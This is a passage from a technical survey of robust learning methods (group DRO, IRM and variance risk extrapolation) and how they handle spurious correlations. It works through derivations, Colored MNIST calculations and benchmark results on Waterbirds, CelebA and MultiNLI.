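Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 1 and 0.2. With $\eta_q=0.01$, after 100 updates of each weight, the first group has $e^{0.8}\approx2.2$ times the weight of the second. The ratio keeps growing until training brings the first group's loss down to the second's.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that averaging the models produced over $T$ steps gives a model whose worst-group risk approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Their bound on the gap grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of groups. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, but the algorithm was stable on them in practice and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

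### Why the minimax solution need not be invariant

If the groups are the training environments, this objective looks like a small version of the worst case over all environments that IRM was meant to address. Arjovsky and colleagues show that it is closer to ERM. They consider a slightly more general objective, in which each environment has a constant baseline $r_e$:

$$\min_f\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\ \big(R^e(f)-r_e\big).$$

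Group DRO is the case where every baseline is zero. Proposition 2 of "Invariant Risk Minimization" states that, under standard regularity conditions, there are non-negative weights $\lambda_e$ for which the minimizer of the robust objective is a stationary point of the weighted average $\sum_e\lambda_e R^e(f)$. At a stationary point, small changes to the model do not affect this average to first order.

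The proof takes a few lines. Write $M$ for the maximum. The problem is then to minimize $M$ subject to $R^e(f)-r_e\le M$ in every environment, and its Lagrangian is

$$M+\sum_e\lambda_e\big(R^e(f)-r_e-M\big).$$

At the solution, the derivatives with respect to $f$ and $M$ are both zero. The first gives $\sum_e\lambda_e\nabla R^e(f)=0$, which is the claim, and the second gives $\sum_e\lambda_e=1$. An environment has weight zero if its risk minus its baseline is below the maximum. The baselines are constants, so they don't appear in the first condition and affect it only through the weights.

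Group DRO over environments is therefore much like ERM on reweighted data, and if every reweighting favours the spurious feature, group DRO will too. This is what happens in the regression problem introduced earlier, where a cause $X_1$ produces $Y$, which produces an effect $X_2$, and the variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has a mean squared error of

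$$R^e=\sigma^2\big[(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2\big]+b^2.$$

The error is linear in $\sigma^2$, so a weighted average over the two environments equals the error in a single environment with some variance $\bar\sigma^2$ between 10 and 20. The best weight on the effect in that environment is $\bar\sigma^2/(\bar\sigma^2+1)$. The robust solution therefore puts a weight between 0.909 and 0.952 on the effect whatever the baselines, while the invariant predictor puts no weight on it.

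With zero baselines, the environment with the larger variance always has the higher risk, so group DRO fits only that environment. It gives the effect a weight of 0.95, slightly more than ERM does. Its worst training risk is 0.95, compared with 20 for the invariant predictor.

A baseline is meant to keep a noisy environment from dominating in this way. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) gives the example of data from a bad camera. No model does well on such data, so plain group DRO makes performance much worse everywhere else to improve it slightly there.

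Arjovsky and colleagues mention one remedy, subtracting the variance of $Y$ in each environment from its risk, which amounts to maximizing the smallest explained variance. Słowik and Bottou discuss subtracting the lowest risk that the same kind of model can reach when trained on that environment alone. The difference is the *regret*, the extra risk from using one shared model instead of a dedicated one. The table shows each choice applied to the regression problem.

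| Objective | Baselines for $\sigma^2=10$ and $20$ | Weight on the cause | Weight on the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Group DRO | 0 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Variance of $Y$ subtracted | 20 and 40 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Regret | 0.91 and 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Invariant predictor | – | 1 | 0 |

The regret version works as intended, and its solution has a risk within 0.01 of the best achievable in both environments. But the best model for each environment relies on the effect, so regret penalizes the invariant predictor, which would generalize, by about 9 in one environment and 19 in the other.

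Słowik and Bottou extend Proposition 2 to local minima of non-convex losses and to infinite families of distributions. They also prove a converse, that any local minimum of a weighted average is a local minimum of the robust objective for suitable baselines. Choosing baselines is therefore equivalent to choosing weights. Słowik and Bottou advise practitioners to find the best achievable risk on each group first, because no shared model of the same kind can beat it. If that risk is unacceptable for some group, group DRO cannot help, and the data or the model has to change.

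However, a stationary point need not be a minimum. Sagawa and colleagues construct a problem with two examples in which the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimizing any weighted average of the losses gives a worst loss of 1. They conclude that reweighting cannot always replace group DRO. Słowik and Bottou accept that this can happen but doubt that it matters for large networks, whose loss surfaces during training are nearly flat apart from a few directions that curve upwards. They add that algorithms of the type Sagawa and colleagues use would not find such a solution. If they are right, the main practical advantage of group DRO is that it finds the weights automatically.

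### Environments or combinations of attribute and label

Proposition 2 is a problem for group DRO only if every weighted average of the groups favours the spurious feature, which depends on how the groups are defined. Colored MNIST shows how much the choice of groups matters. The table gives the worst-group error of the colour rule and the shape rule.

| Groups | Worst error, colour rule | Worst error, shape rule |
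|---|---|---|
| The two training environments | 20% | 25% |
| The four combinations of colour and label | 100% | 25% |

When the groups are the training environments, group DRO favours the colour rule over the shape rule because colour has the lower error in both environments. When the groups are the four combinations of colour and label, it favours the shape rule. The colour rule makes no errors on red images with label 1 or green images with label 0, but it misclassifies every image in the other two groups, which together make up 15% of the training data. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so the shape rule misclassifies a quarter of the images in every group.

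No rule has a lower worst-group error than the shape rule. When the four groups have equal weight, colour matches the label half the time and carries no information about it, so the lowest possible average error is the shape rule's 25%. A rule's worst-group error cannot be lower than its average error.

The choice of groups also determines which test sets the guarantee covers. If the groups are the two training environments, it covers mixtures in which colour matches the label between 80% and 90% of the time. This excludes the test environment, where colour matches 10% of the time. If the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, the guarantee does cover the test environment, which has 5% of its images in each of the two groups where colour matches the label and 45% in each of the other two. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the same contrast in their regression problem, where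 robust learning generalizes to environments between those in training, while IRM can also extrapolate beyond them.

Results from trained networks match this arithmetic. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that group DRO with the original environments had a worst-group accuracy of 10.1% on Colored MNIST, no better than ERM. The same algorithm reached 69.7%, close to the 75% attainable from digit shape alone, when its groups combined the label with a split inferred from other networks' mistakes.

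Group DRO does not strictly need colour labels if one environment reverses the correlation between colour and the class label. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes a version of Colored MNIST with three groups, in which colour contradicts the label 20%, 10% and 90% of the time. A classifier that relies on colour has a worst-group error of 90%, so group DRO favours shape even though no group is defined by colour. In the paper's experiments with some group labels missing, a variant that trains against the worst assignment of the missing labels was 4 points more accurate on the reversed group than group DRO with partial labels, but 11 points less accurate than group DRO with full labels.

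Group DRO therefore discards a spurious feature entirely only if some weighted mixture of the groups makes that feature useless. In practice, this usually requires someone to identify the spurious attribute and label it in the training data, which must also include examples where the attribute predicts the wrong label. IRM requires less prior knowledge of the spurious attribute, since it can select shape on Colored MNIST without anyone having identified colour as the problem.

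*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes group DRO as a method for observed group shift. It cannot protect a group that is absent from training, coarse groups can hide failures within them, and small groups give noisy estimates of risk. IRM also fails when it has too few environments, but group DRO depends on which combinations of attribute and label the data contain rather than on the number of environments.

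### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues used groups of this kind, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, on three datasets:

- **Waterbirds** consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 are in the smallest group, waterbirds on land.
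- **CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. There are 162,770 training images, of which 1,387 show blond men.
- **MultiNLI** consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are associated with contradiction. Of 206,175 training pairs, 1,521 are entailments with a negation word.

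They fine-tuned pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the text. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. For the tuned rows, they chose each method's settings by its accuracy on validation data.

| Dataset | Training | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
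| | Strong weight penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| | Tuned | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | Strong weight penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | Tuned | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
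| | Tuned | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as empirical risk minimization on CelebA and almost the same on MultiNLI. Both methods fitted nearly every training example, and once the loss is close to zero in every group, minimizing the largest group loss has little further effect. Group DRO therefore shares IRMv1's weakness when a model interpolates its training data.

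Group DRO worked once the researchers kept the model from fitting the training data perfectly. They either raised the penalty on large weights by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or stopped training early, after one pass over the images or three over the text. The model then had to make some training errors. With ERM, these errors fell on the rare groups, where they barely affect the average, while group DRO spread them more evenly. The stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

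The early-stopping rows exaggerate group DRO's advantage over ERM, because stopping early makes ERM much worse. On CelebA, group DRO reaches 88.3% and ERM 25.0% with early stopping, but 88.9% and 47.8% when each method has its own best settings. The gain is still large, though group DRO's average accuracy is two points lower.

Much of the gain on images comes from balancing the groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with ordinary average loss but sampled each group equally often, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. But on MultiNLI, equal sampling gave 64.8%, lower than ERM, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group. The weights that group DRO learned seemed to matter a great deal on that dataset.

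Later runs do not confirm this last result. Pezeshki and colleagues averaged over ten runs and used human group labels to tune all three methods on MultiNLI, obtaining 73.4% for group DRO, 71.3% for reweighting by group and 72.0% for ERM. On Waterbirds, reweighting was slightly better than group DRO (87.3% against 86.5%). Group DRO kept a clear lead only on CelebA (88.3% against 82.6%).

Even with strong regularization, the smallest groups generalize worst. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group, compared with 1.0 on the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add a term to each group's training loss that shrinks with its size $n_g$:

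$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\Big(\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big).$$

Here $\hat R_g$ is the average training loss on group $g$. The added term makes the loss on small groups look higher than it is, so they get more weight. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, though it lowered average accuracy there by three points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. The constant $C$ has to be tuned because too large a value worsens performance on the bigger groups.

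Tuning depends on group labels, since the researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. For Waterbirds, they also balanced the backgrounds within each class of the validation set, which they could do only because they made the images themselves. They expect tuning to be noisier when the validation data are as skewed as the training data.

The groups need not be exact, though. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty.

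A model can have high worst-group accuracy and still use the background. Guan (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization for Solving Out-Of-Domain Generalization*, tested for this more directly by placing each test bird on both a green and a blue background and counting how often the model was right on both. Group DRO was right on both for 95.8% of birds when the training backgrounds were unrelated to the class, but for only 84.3% when 90% of the training backgrounds matched the class, so it still used the background to some extent. Guan trained with a standard weight penalty, under which group DRO tends to work less well. ERM's figures, 79.4% and 68.7%, are a poor comparison because ERM called almost every bird a landbird when the backgrounds were unrelated to the class, and 78% of the test birds are landbirds.

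### Unlabelled and multiple spurious attributes

The 2019 gains have held up in newer experiments on similar data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trained all methods with the same optimizer. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.3% for group DRO and 74.1% for ERM, and on CelebA it was 87.6% for group DRO and 44.8% for ERM. Cases with missing attribute labels or several spurious attributes are harder.

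Group DRO loses most of its benefit without attribute labels. Pezeshki and colleagues tried using the classes as groups, which requires no extra labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 67.3%, about the same as ERM's 66.4%. On CelebA it was 68.4%, up from ERM's 54.3% but 20 points below the result with attribute labels. Grouping by class can correct for a rare class, such as blond hair, but each class still contains both images where the spurious attribute predicts the class correctly and images where it doesn't.

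*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO and many other corrections assume attribute labels, which are rarely available in practice. Corrections were usually weaker with labels inferred by an automatic method than with true labels.

Having more than one spurious attribute is a problem for group DRO even when all the labels are available, because each additional binary attribute doubles the number of groups. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) argues that the smallest groups then contain too few examples to represent the variety within them, however much weight they receive.

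Alavi tested group DRO on telling cats from dogs, using 8,000 small training images with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. The chance that all four mismatch the label is 1 in 160,000, so a training set of this size will probably contain no such image. ERM reached 99.2% accuracy on data like the training data and 0% on the worst of the 16 cue combinations. Group DRO, with labels for all four cues, raised accuracy on the worst combination to 34.4%. A model using only the animals could reach about 73%, and training on images with all four cues randomized gave 70.9%.

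This failure comes from the objective, not the optimizer. The objective takes a maximum over groups with data, so a group with no examples has no effect on it. Group DRO does much better when there are only two attributes and enough examples of each combination. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car, it scored 80.5%, compared with 20.0% for ERM.

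When only some of the attributes are labelled, correcting a model's reliance on one can make it worse on examples where another misleads it, an effect called Whac-a-Mole. Alavi explains this with a linear model in which each cue contributes the logarithm of its odds of being right. Suppose the invariant feature is right 90% of the time and contributes 2.2, while the background and a watermark are each right 95% of the time and contribute 2.9. The model answers correctly when the contributions for the true label outweigh those against it.

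| Cues that mislead | Total with both cues in use | Total after the watermark is neutralized |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 |
| Background and watermark | 2.2 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.6 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 |

In the first row, the watermark had been cancelling out the misleading background, so the model gets those images wrong once the watermark is removed. In the second row, the total improves but remains negative. Alavi proves that, in this model, neutralizing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

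Both effects appeared in bird photographs with a misleading background and watermark. Training the network to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Alavi neutralized the cues by editing images, but group DRO with labels for the background alone should behave similarly if it weights the groups so that the background becomes uninformative. Nothing in its objective would then discourage use of the watermark.

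Even with correct group labels, the objective assumes that the distribution of examples within each group will stay the same at test time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing for shifts within groups as well as changes in their proportions.

### Uses in training language models

Group labels for text are sometimes easy to obtain. Sagawa and colleagues used a list of four words to find negation in MultiNLI. *RobustDebias* (2026), which addresses social bias in language models, similarly defines groups by the demographics that appear in the training sentences. This approach works for attributes that can be recognized from the wording, but many spurious features of text cannot.

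Other work keeps the algorithm but defines the groups differently. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply it to reinforcement learning, where a language model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Their groups are difficulty levels, which they estimate from the model's recent success on each problem and update as it improves. One version gives more weight to groups with a high average loss, rather than a high total loss, so that common, easy problems do not dominate. A second version keeps the total number of attempts fixed but assigns more of them to groups where the outcome is uncertain.

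They tested both versions on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, measuring how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem was correct. The first version improved this rate by an average of 10.6% in relative terms over a standard method that treats all problems alike, and the second by 10.1%. The results suggest that group DRO's adaptive weighting is useful well beyond image classification. They are not evidence that the method makes language models rely less on spurious features, because difficulty is not a spurious attribute and a model can solve both easy and hard problems using the same unreliable cue.

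## Penalizing differences in risk between environments

Group DRO still uses colour when its groups are the two Colored MNIST environments, because it minimizes the worst-case risk only over mixtures of them, and colour matches the label between 80% and 90% of the time in all of these mixtures. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) extend this objective to a wider range of data. They assume that future data will differ in the same ways as the training environments, but that the differences may be larger. As the assumed differences grow without limit, the objective favours models whose risk is the same in every environment.

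### Extrapolating with negative weights

Group DRO maximizes a weighted sum of the risks over all non-negative weights that sum to 1. *Minimax risk extrapolation* (MM-REx) also allows negative weights, down to a chosen minimum $q_{\min}$:

$$\min_f\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{e=1}^m q_e R^e(f),\qquad \sum_e q_e=1,\quad q_e\ge q_{\min}.$$

The worst choice of weights is easy to find. Every environment gets at least $q_{\min}$, and the sum is largest when all the remaining weight, $1-mq_{\min}$, goes to the environment with the highest risk. If $\bar R$ is the average risk, the inner maximum is therefore

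$$(1-mq_{\min})\max_e R^e+q_{\min}\sum_e R^e\;=\;\bar R+(1-mq_{\min})\big(\max_e R^e-\bar R\big).$$

So MM-REx minimizes the average risk plus a penalty on how far the worst risk exceeds that average. When $q_{\min}=1/m$, the penalty vanishes, which gives ERM with each environment weighted equally. When $q_{\min}=0$, the objective is that of group DRO. As $q_{\min}$ falls towards minus infinity, the objective grows without limit for any model whose risks are unequal.

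Negative weights can represent environments outside the range of the training data, because risk is linear in the data distribution and a weighted sum of risks is therefore the risk on the same weighted sum of distributions. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 90% of the time in the first training environment and 80% in the second. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 represent data in which colour matches the label 75% of the time, since −0.5 × 90 + 1.5 × 80 = 75, and weights of −7 and 8 represent the test environment exactly. Other weights represent data that could not exist. With weights of 8 and −7, colour would match the label 160% of the time, and some images would have negative probability. The objective is still well defined, because computing it takes only the training risks.

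### Penalizing the variance or the standard deviation

For practical use, Krueger and colleagues recommend a different penalty, which they found simpler, more stable and more effective. *Variance risk extrapolation* (V-REx) adds up the risks and penalizes their variance:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{e=1}^m R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big).$$

With $\beta=0$ this objective is ERM, and as $\beta$ grows, making the risks equal matters more than making them low. The penalty can make a model worse in the environment where it does best. On Colored MNIST this is desirable, because the low error in the first environment comes from colour.

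*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaces the variance with the standard deviation and the sum with the average, which gives the objective $\bar R+\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}(R^1,\dots,R^m)$. With two environments, the standard deviation and the amount by which the worst risk exceeds the average are both half the gap between the two risks, so this objective is the same as MM-REx when $\gamma=1-2q_{\min}$. With more environments, Xie and colleagues prove that some value of $\gamma$ matches MM-REx for any given model, but this value can differ between models.

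A small calculation shows how the three penalties differ. Take a rule for Colored MNIST that follows colour a fraction $p$ of the time and shape otherwise. Its error rates are

$$0.25-0.15p\ \text{ and }\ 0.25-0.05p\ \text{ in training},\qquad 0.25+0.65p\ \text{ at test}.$$

The training errors differ by $0.1p$, so their variance is $0.0025p^2$, and the V-REx objective is

$$0.5-0.2p+0.0025\,\beta p^2.$$

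For $\beta$ up to 40, the best choice is $p=1$, the pure colour rule. Above 40 it is $p=40/\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Share of decisions that follow colour | Average training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | 100% | 15% | 90% |
| 100 | 40% | 21% | 51% |
| 400 | 10% | 24% | 31.5% |
| 4,000 | 1% | 24.9% | 25.7% |

The use of colour shrinks as $\beta$ grows but never reaches zero. Using a little colour lowers the average error in proportion to $p$ but raises the variance only in proportion to $p^2$, so a small enough amount always lowers the objective.

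MM-REx behaves differently, because its objective is linear in $p$:

$$0.25-(0.05+0.1\,q_{\min})\,p.$$

If $q_{\min}$ is above −0.5, the best rule always follows colour, and if it is below −0.5, the best rule never does. At −0.5, the range of weights extends just far enough to include the environment in which colour matches the label 75% of the time and is exactly as reliable as shape. The standard-deviation penalty has the same kind of switch at $\gamma=2$.

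An objective that removes differences in risk exactly has a sharp corner where the risks are equal, which makes it harder to optimize. Krueger and colleagues suggest that V-REx did better than MM-REx in their experiments because V-REx's gradient changes smoothly near that point.

Xie and colleagues also propose choosing $\gamma$ without test data by treating the $m$ training environments as a random sample from a larger population. If $\gamma=1.96/\sqrt m$, the central limit theorem implies that $\bar R+\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}$ exceeds the population's average risk with a probability of about 97.5%. For two environments, this gives $\gamma=1.39$, which is below 2, so this setting would leave the colour rule in place on Colored MNIST. The scheme protects against an unlucky sample of ordinary environments, but the Colored MNIST test environment is far outside the range of the training data. The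 normal approximation is also rough with only two or three environments.

Equal risk does not by itself favour shape over colour. Random guessing gives an error of 50% in both environments, so the method also depends on the term that lowers the risk. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues trained networks to reach a preset risk of about 0.5 in both training environments instead of minimizing the risk. The networks used colour and ignored shape. Their accuracy was almost the same when the researchers raised the label noise from 25% to 50%, the level at which a digit's shape carries no information about its label.

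### Results on Colored MNIST

Networks trained on the actual images behave much as the calculation predicts. Krueger and colleagues reused the settings Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRMv1 and changed only the penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
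| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network trained on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Penalizing risk differences raises accuracy from a failing level to near 75%, the most any rule based on shape can achieve. But these figures show what the penalties can do when their settings are tuned on the test set. The differences between V-REx, IRM and MM-REx are also too small, given the variation between runs, to rank the three.

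The comparison with group DRO is better supported because it follows from the objective. Krueger and colleagues varied $\beta$ and found the lowest worst-case training risk at $\beta=100$. That model is the best by group DRO's criterion, although larger values of $\beta$ gave more consistent performance across environments.

### Equal risk and causes

A model that uses only invariant features can still have different risks in different environments, because its risk also depends on how noisy the labels are, given those features, and on how many hard examples each environment contains. On Colored MNIST, both are equal across environments because 25% of labels are flipped at random in each. IRM assumes less, since it requires only that the average label for a given value of the representation stay the same.

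Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems showing that requiring equal risk across environments can identify the causes of $Y$ when the noise is equal. Both theorems assume that the inputs include all the direct causes of $Y$, that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the best achievable loss is the same for every input.

Their Theorem 1 concerns linear models in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus normally distributed noise. Suppose that, for each input variable, three environments fix it at different values. Then a linear predictor with the same mean squared error in all the environments must have the true causal coefficients, which are zero for every variable that is not a direct cause of the target.

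To prove this, suppose some coefficients are wrong, and among the variables with wrong coefficients, pick one that causes none of the others. If an environment fixes this variable at $x$, the prediction error contains the term $\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is the mistake in its coefficient. The risk, measured as mean squared error, is then a quadratic function of $x$ with leading term $\alpha^2x^2$. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so the risk cannot be the same at three different values of $x$ unless $\alpha$ is zero.

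Requiring equal risk across environments is less strict than invariant causal prediction, which compares the whole distribution of prediction errors. It still takes 30 environments for ten variables, and each environment must fix one variable at a chosen value. Such data could come from a carefully designed experiment, but not from a collection of photographs from different countries.

Theorem 2 drops linearity and allows predictors of any form, but assumes equal risk under every intervention on the inputs. The loss must be one that only the true probabilities minimize, such as the logistic loss. The causal mechanism of $Y$ has the same risk in every environment because the noise is constant. Any other predictor differs from the mechanism on some input, and it has a higher risk than the mechanism in the environment that always produces that input. So the mechanism is the only predictor that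 satisfies the principle. Krueger and colleagues offer this result only for insight, since it requires infinitely many environments.

### When the noise differs between environments

The regression problem used earlier, in which a cause $X_1$ produces $Y$ and $Y$ produces an effect $X_2$, shows what happens when the noise is unequal. Let $s_1^2$ be the variance of the cause, $s_Y^2$ the noise in $Y$ and $s_2^2$ the noise in the effect. The predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has risk

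$$s_1^2(1-a-b)^2+s_Y^2(1-b)^2+s_2^2b^2.$$

If only one of the three variances changes between environments, the risk stays constant only if the factor that multiplies it is zero.

| What varies | Condition for equal risk | Best predictor that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effect | $b=0$ | The cause alone, $a=1$ |
| Noise in $Y$ | $b=1$ | The effect alone, $a=0$ |
| Variance of the cause | $a+b=1$ | Same as ERM |

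Equalizing risk recovers the causal predictor in the first row, but in the second it selects the effect, which a robust model should ignore. The third row is pure covariate shift, where ERM already finds the best predictor.

In the original problem, the variance of the cause and the noise variance in $Y$ are both 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Equal risk requires a weight of $b=1$ on the effect and $a=0$ on the cause. V-REx with a large $\beta$ therefore puts all the weight on the effect, compared with 94% for ERM. It heavily penalizes the causal predictor, which has risks of 10 and 20.

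Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of this type. When the noise in the effects varied, the mean squared error in the coefficients of the non-causal variables was 0.008 for their method and 0.001 for IRM. When the noise in $Y$ varied, the error was 19.2 for their method and 0.10 for IRM.

They also tried subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each environment's risk, a baseline they credit to Meinshausen and colleagues (2015). This did not solve the problem, and it spoiled the results in the cases that had worked. The regression problem shows why. The baselines are 20 and 40, so the causal predictor's adjusted risks are −10 and −20, which are still unequal. A predictor that always outputs zero has an adjusted risk of 0 in both environments. The right baselines would be 10 and 20, the noise left after predicting $Y$ from its cause, but finding them requires knowing the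 cause.

### Gains under covariate shift

Sensitivity to the difficulty of the data can also help by protecting a model against changes in the mix of inputs, which IRM does not do. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is too limited to distinguish two kinds of input, costly and cheap, and can choose only how often to answer "costly".

Suppose that a missed positive has a loss of 4 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, and that positives make up 30% of one environment and 40% of the other. Always answering "positive" gives risks of 0.7 and 0.6, and both ERM and group DRO choose this rule. If the model instead answers "positive" 80% of the time, regardless of the input, its risk is 0.8 for any mix of positives and negatives. This is the only answer rate that gives both environments the same risk, and it also has the lowest worst-case risk over all mixes. In a new environment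 with only negatives, its risk is still 0.8, while always answering "positive" has a risk of 1. However, its risk is higher on data like the training data.

To test this on images, Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. V-REx outperformed IRM on all three. To check that poor settings did not explain the difference, they drew 340 random settings for each level of shift. At a fairly strong shift, no IRM setting did better than chance, while V-REx beat chance with 4.4% of settings for the class variant, 23.7% for the digit variant and 2.0% for the colour variant. V-REx can therefore succeed where IRM does not, but someone without test data would have been unlikely to find a setting that worked.

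A test on simulated robot control is more convincing in this respect, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength and timing on one task and measured performance on two others. The agent observed a noisy version of the robot's state and a noise-free copy of part of that state. The copy was multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 at test, so it was the more informative signal in training but unreliable at test. Averaged over ten runs, agents trained with the risk penalty outperformed those trained with IRM or ERM on both tasks. Uneven noise also occurs naturally in this setting, but it did not outweigh the penalty's benefit.

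### Which of IRM's failures remain

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST in which IRMv1 prefers a predictor that uses colour poses no problem for V-REx. In the notation used for that example, with $X_1$ for shape, $X_2$ for colour, $a=0.8$ and $b_e=0.6$ or $0.5$, half the mean squared error of $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ is

$$\tfrac12\big[1+w_1^2+w_2^2-2aw_1+2b_ew_2(aw_1-1)\big].$$

The risk is the same in both environments only if $w_2=0$ or $w_1=1/a=1.25$. When $w_1=1.25$, the risk is lowest at $w_2=0$, which gives a predictor that also uses only shape but whose outputs are too large. The best predictor with equal risks is therefore $0.8X_1$, which the full IRM constraint also selects. The predictor that causes IRMv1 to fail has risks of about 0.151 and 0.167, and V-REx ranks it below the shape predictor once $\beta$ exceeds roughly 610.

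Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) confirm in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* that V-REx alone resolves this case, though they then combine it with IRMv1. On images with the same noise rates, test accuracy was 82.9% for V-REx, 76.8% for IRMv1 and 73.3% for ERM. A classifier that used shape perfectly would score 90%.

V-REx can also avoid a failure of the full IRM constraint. In the problem where two features each have a fixed relation to the label but one is often uninformative, IRM may select this feature because it does well on average in training. If the share of uninformative cases differs between training environments, the risk of a predictor that relies on this feature also differs, and a large $\beta$ makes V-REx favour the feature that is equally informative everywhere.

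Having too few environments is as much of a problem for V-REx as for IRM. In the colour-and-border example, the rule that combines the number of red cues with shape has the same error in both training environments. Its variance penalty is therefore zero, and V-REx selects it at every value of $\beta$.

Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems on linear models with too few environments to V-REx in two corollaries, each with an additional condition.

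Corollary E.1 assumes that the spurious features have the same variance in every environment. Given the label, the weighted combination of these features that satisfies the IRM constraint then has the same distribution in every environment. Any predictor that uses this combination and the invariant features therefore has the same risk in every environment. At least one such predictor has a lower V-REx objective than the invariant predictor for every $\beta$, including infinity.

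If the variances differ, this combination no longer has equal risks, but another may. The weights in Corollary E.2 make the combination's mean divided by its standard deviation the same in every environment. The error rate depends only on this ratio, so it is also the same everywhere. IRM instead requires the mean divided by the variance to be constant.

For example, suppose two spurious features have means $(3,1)$ and variance 1 in one environment, and means $(2,4)$ and variance 4 in the other. The log-odds of the label are a multiple of the combined feature, and IRM requires this multiple to be the same in both environments.

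| Weights on the two features | Error rates | Multiples in the log-odds | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,2)/\sqrt5$ | 1.3% and 1.3% | 4.5 and 2.2 | Equal error |
| $(0,1)$ | 16% and 2.3% | 2 and 2 | IRM constraint |

Each test rejects the combination that the other accepts, but neither excludes spurious features altogether.

In Corollary E.2, a predictor that uses only spurious features beats the invariant predictor if the ratio of mean to standard deviation for those features is large enough. It has to exceed the ratio for the invariant features when the two labels are equally common, and be somewhat larger still when they are not. In simulations by Rosenfeld and colleagues, this result held for about as many environments as the corresponding result for IRM.

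However, the corollary covers only the error rate, and networks train on smoother losses. In the example, the combined feature is twice as large in the second environment as in the first. This does not affect the error rate of a rule that uses only the feature's sign, but it does change the logistic loss. V-REx trained on that loss could therefore still penalize a difference that does not appear in the error rate.

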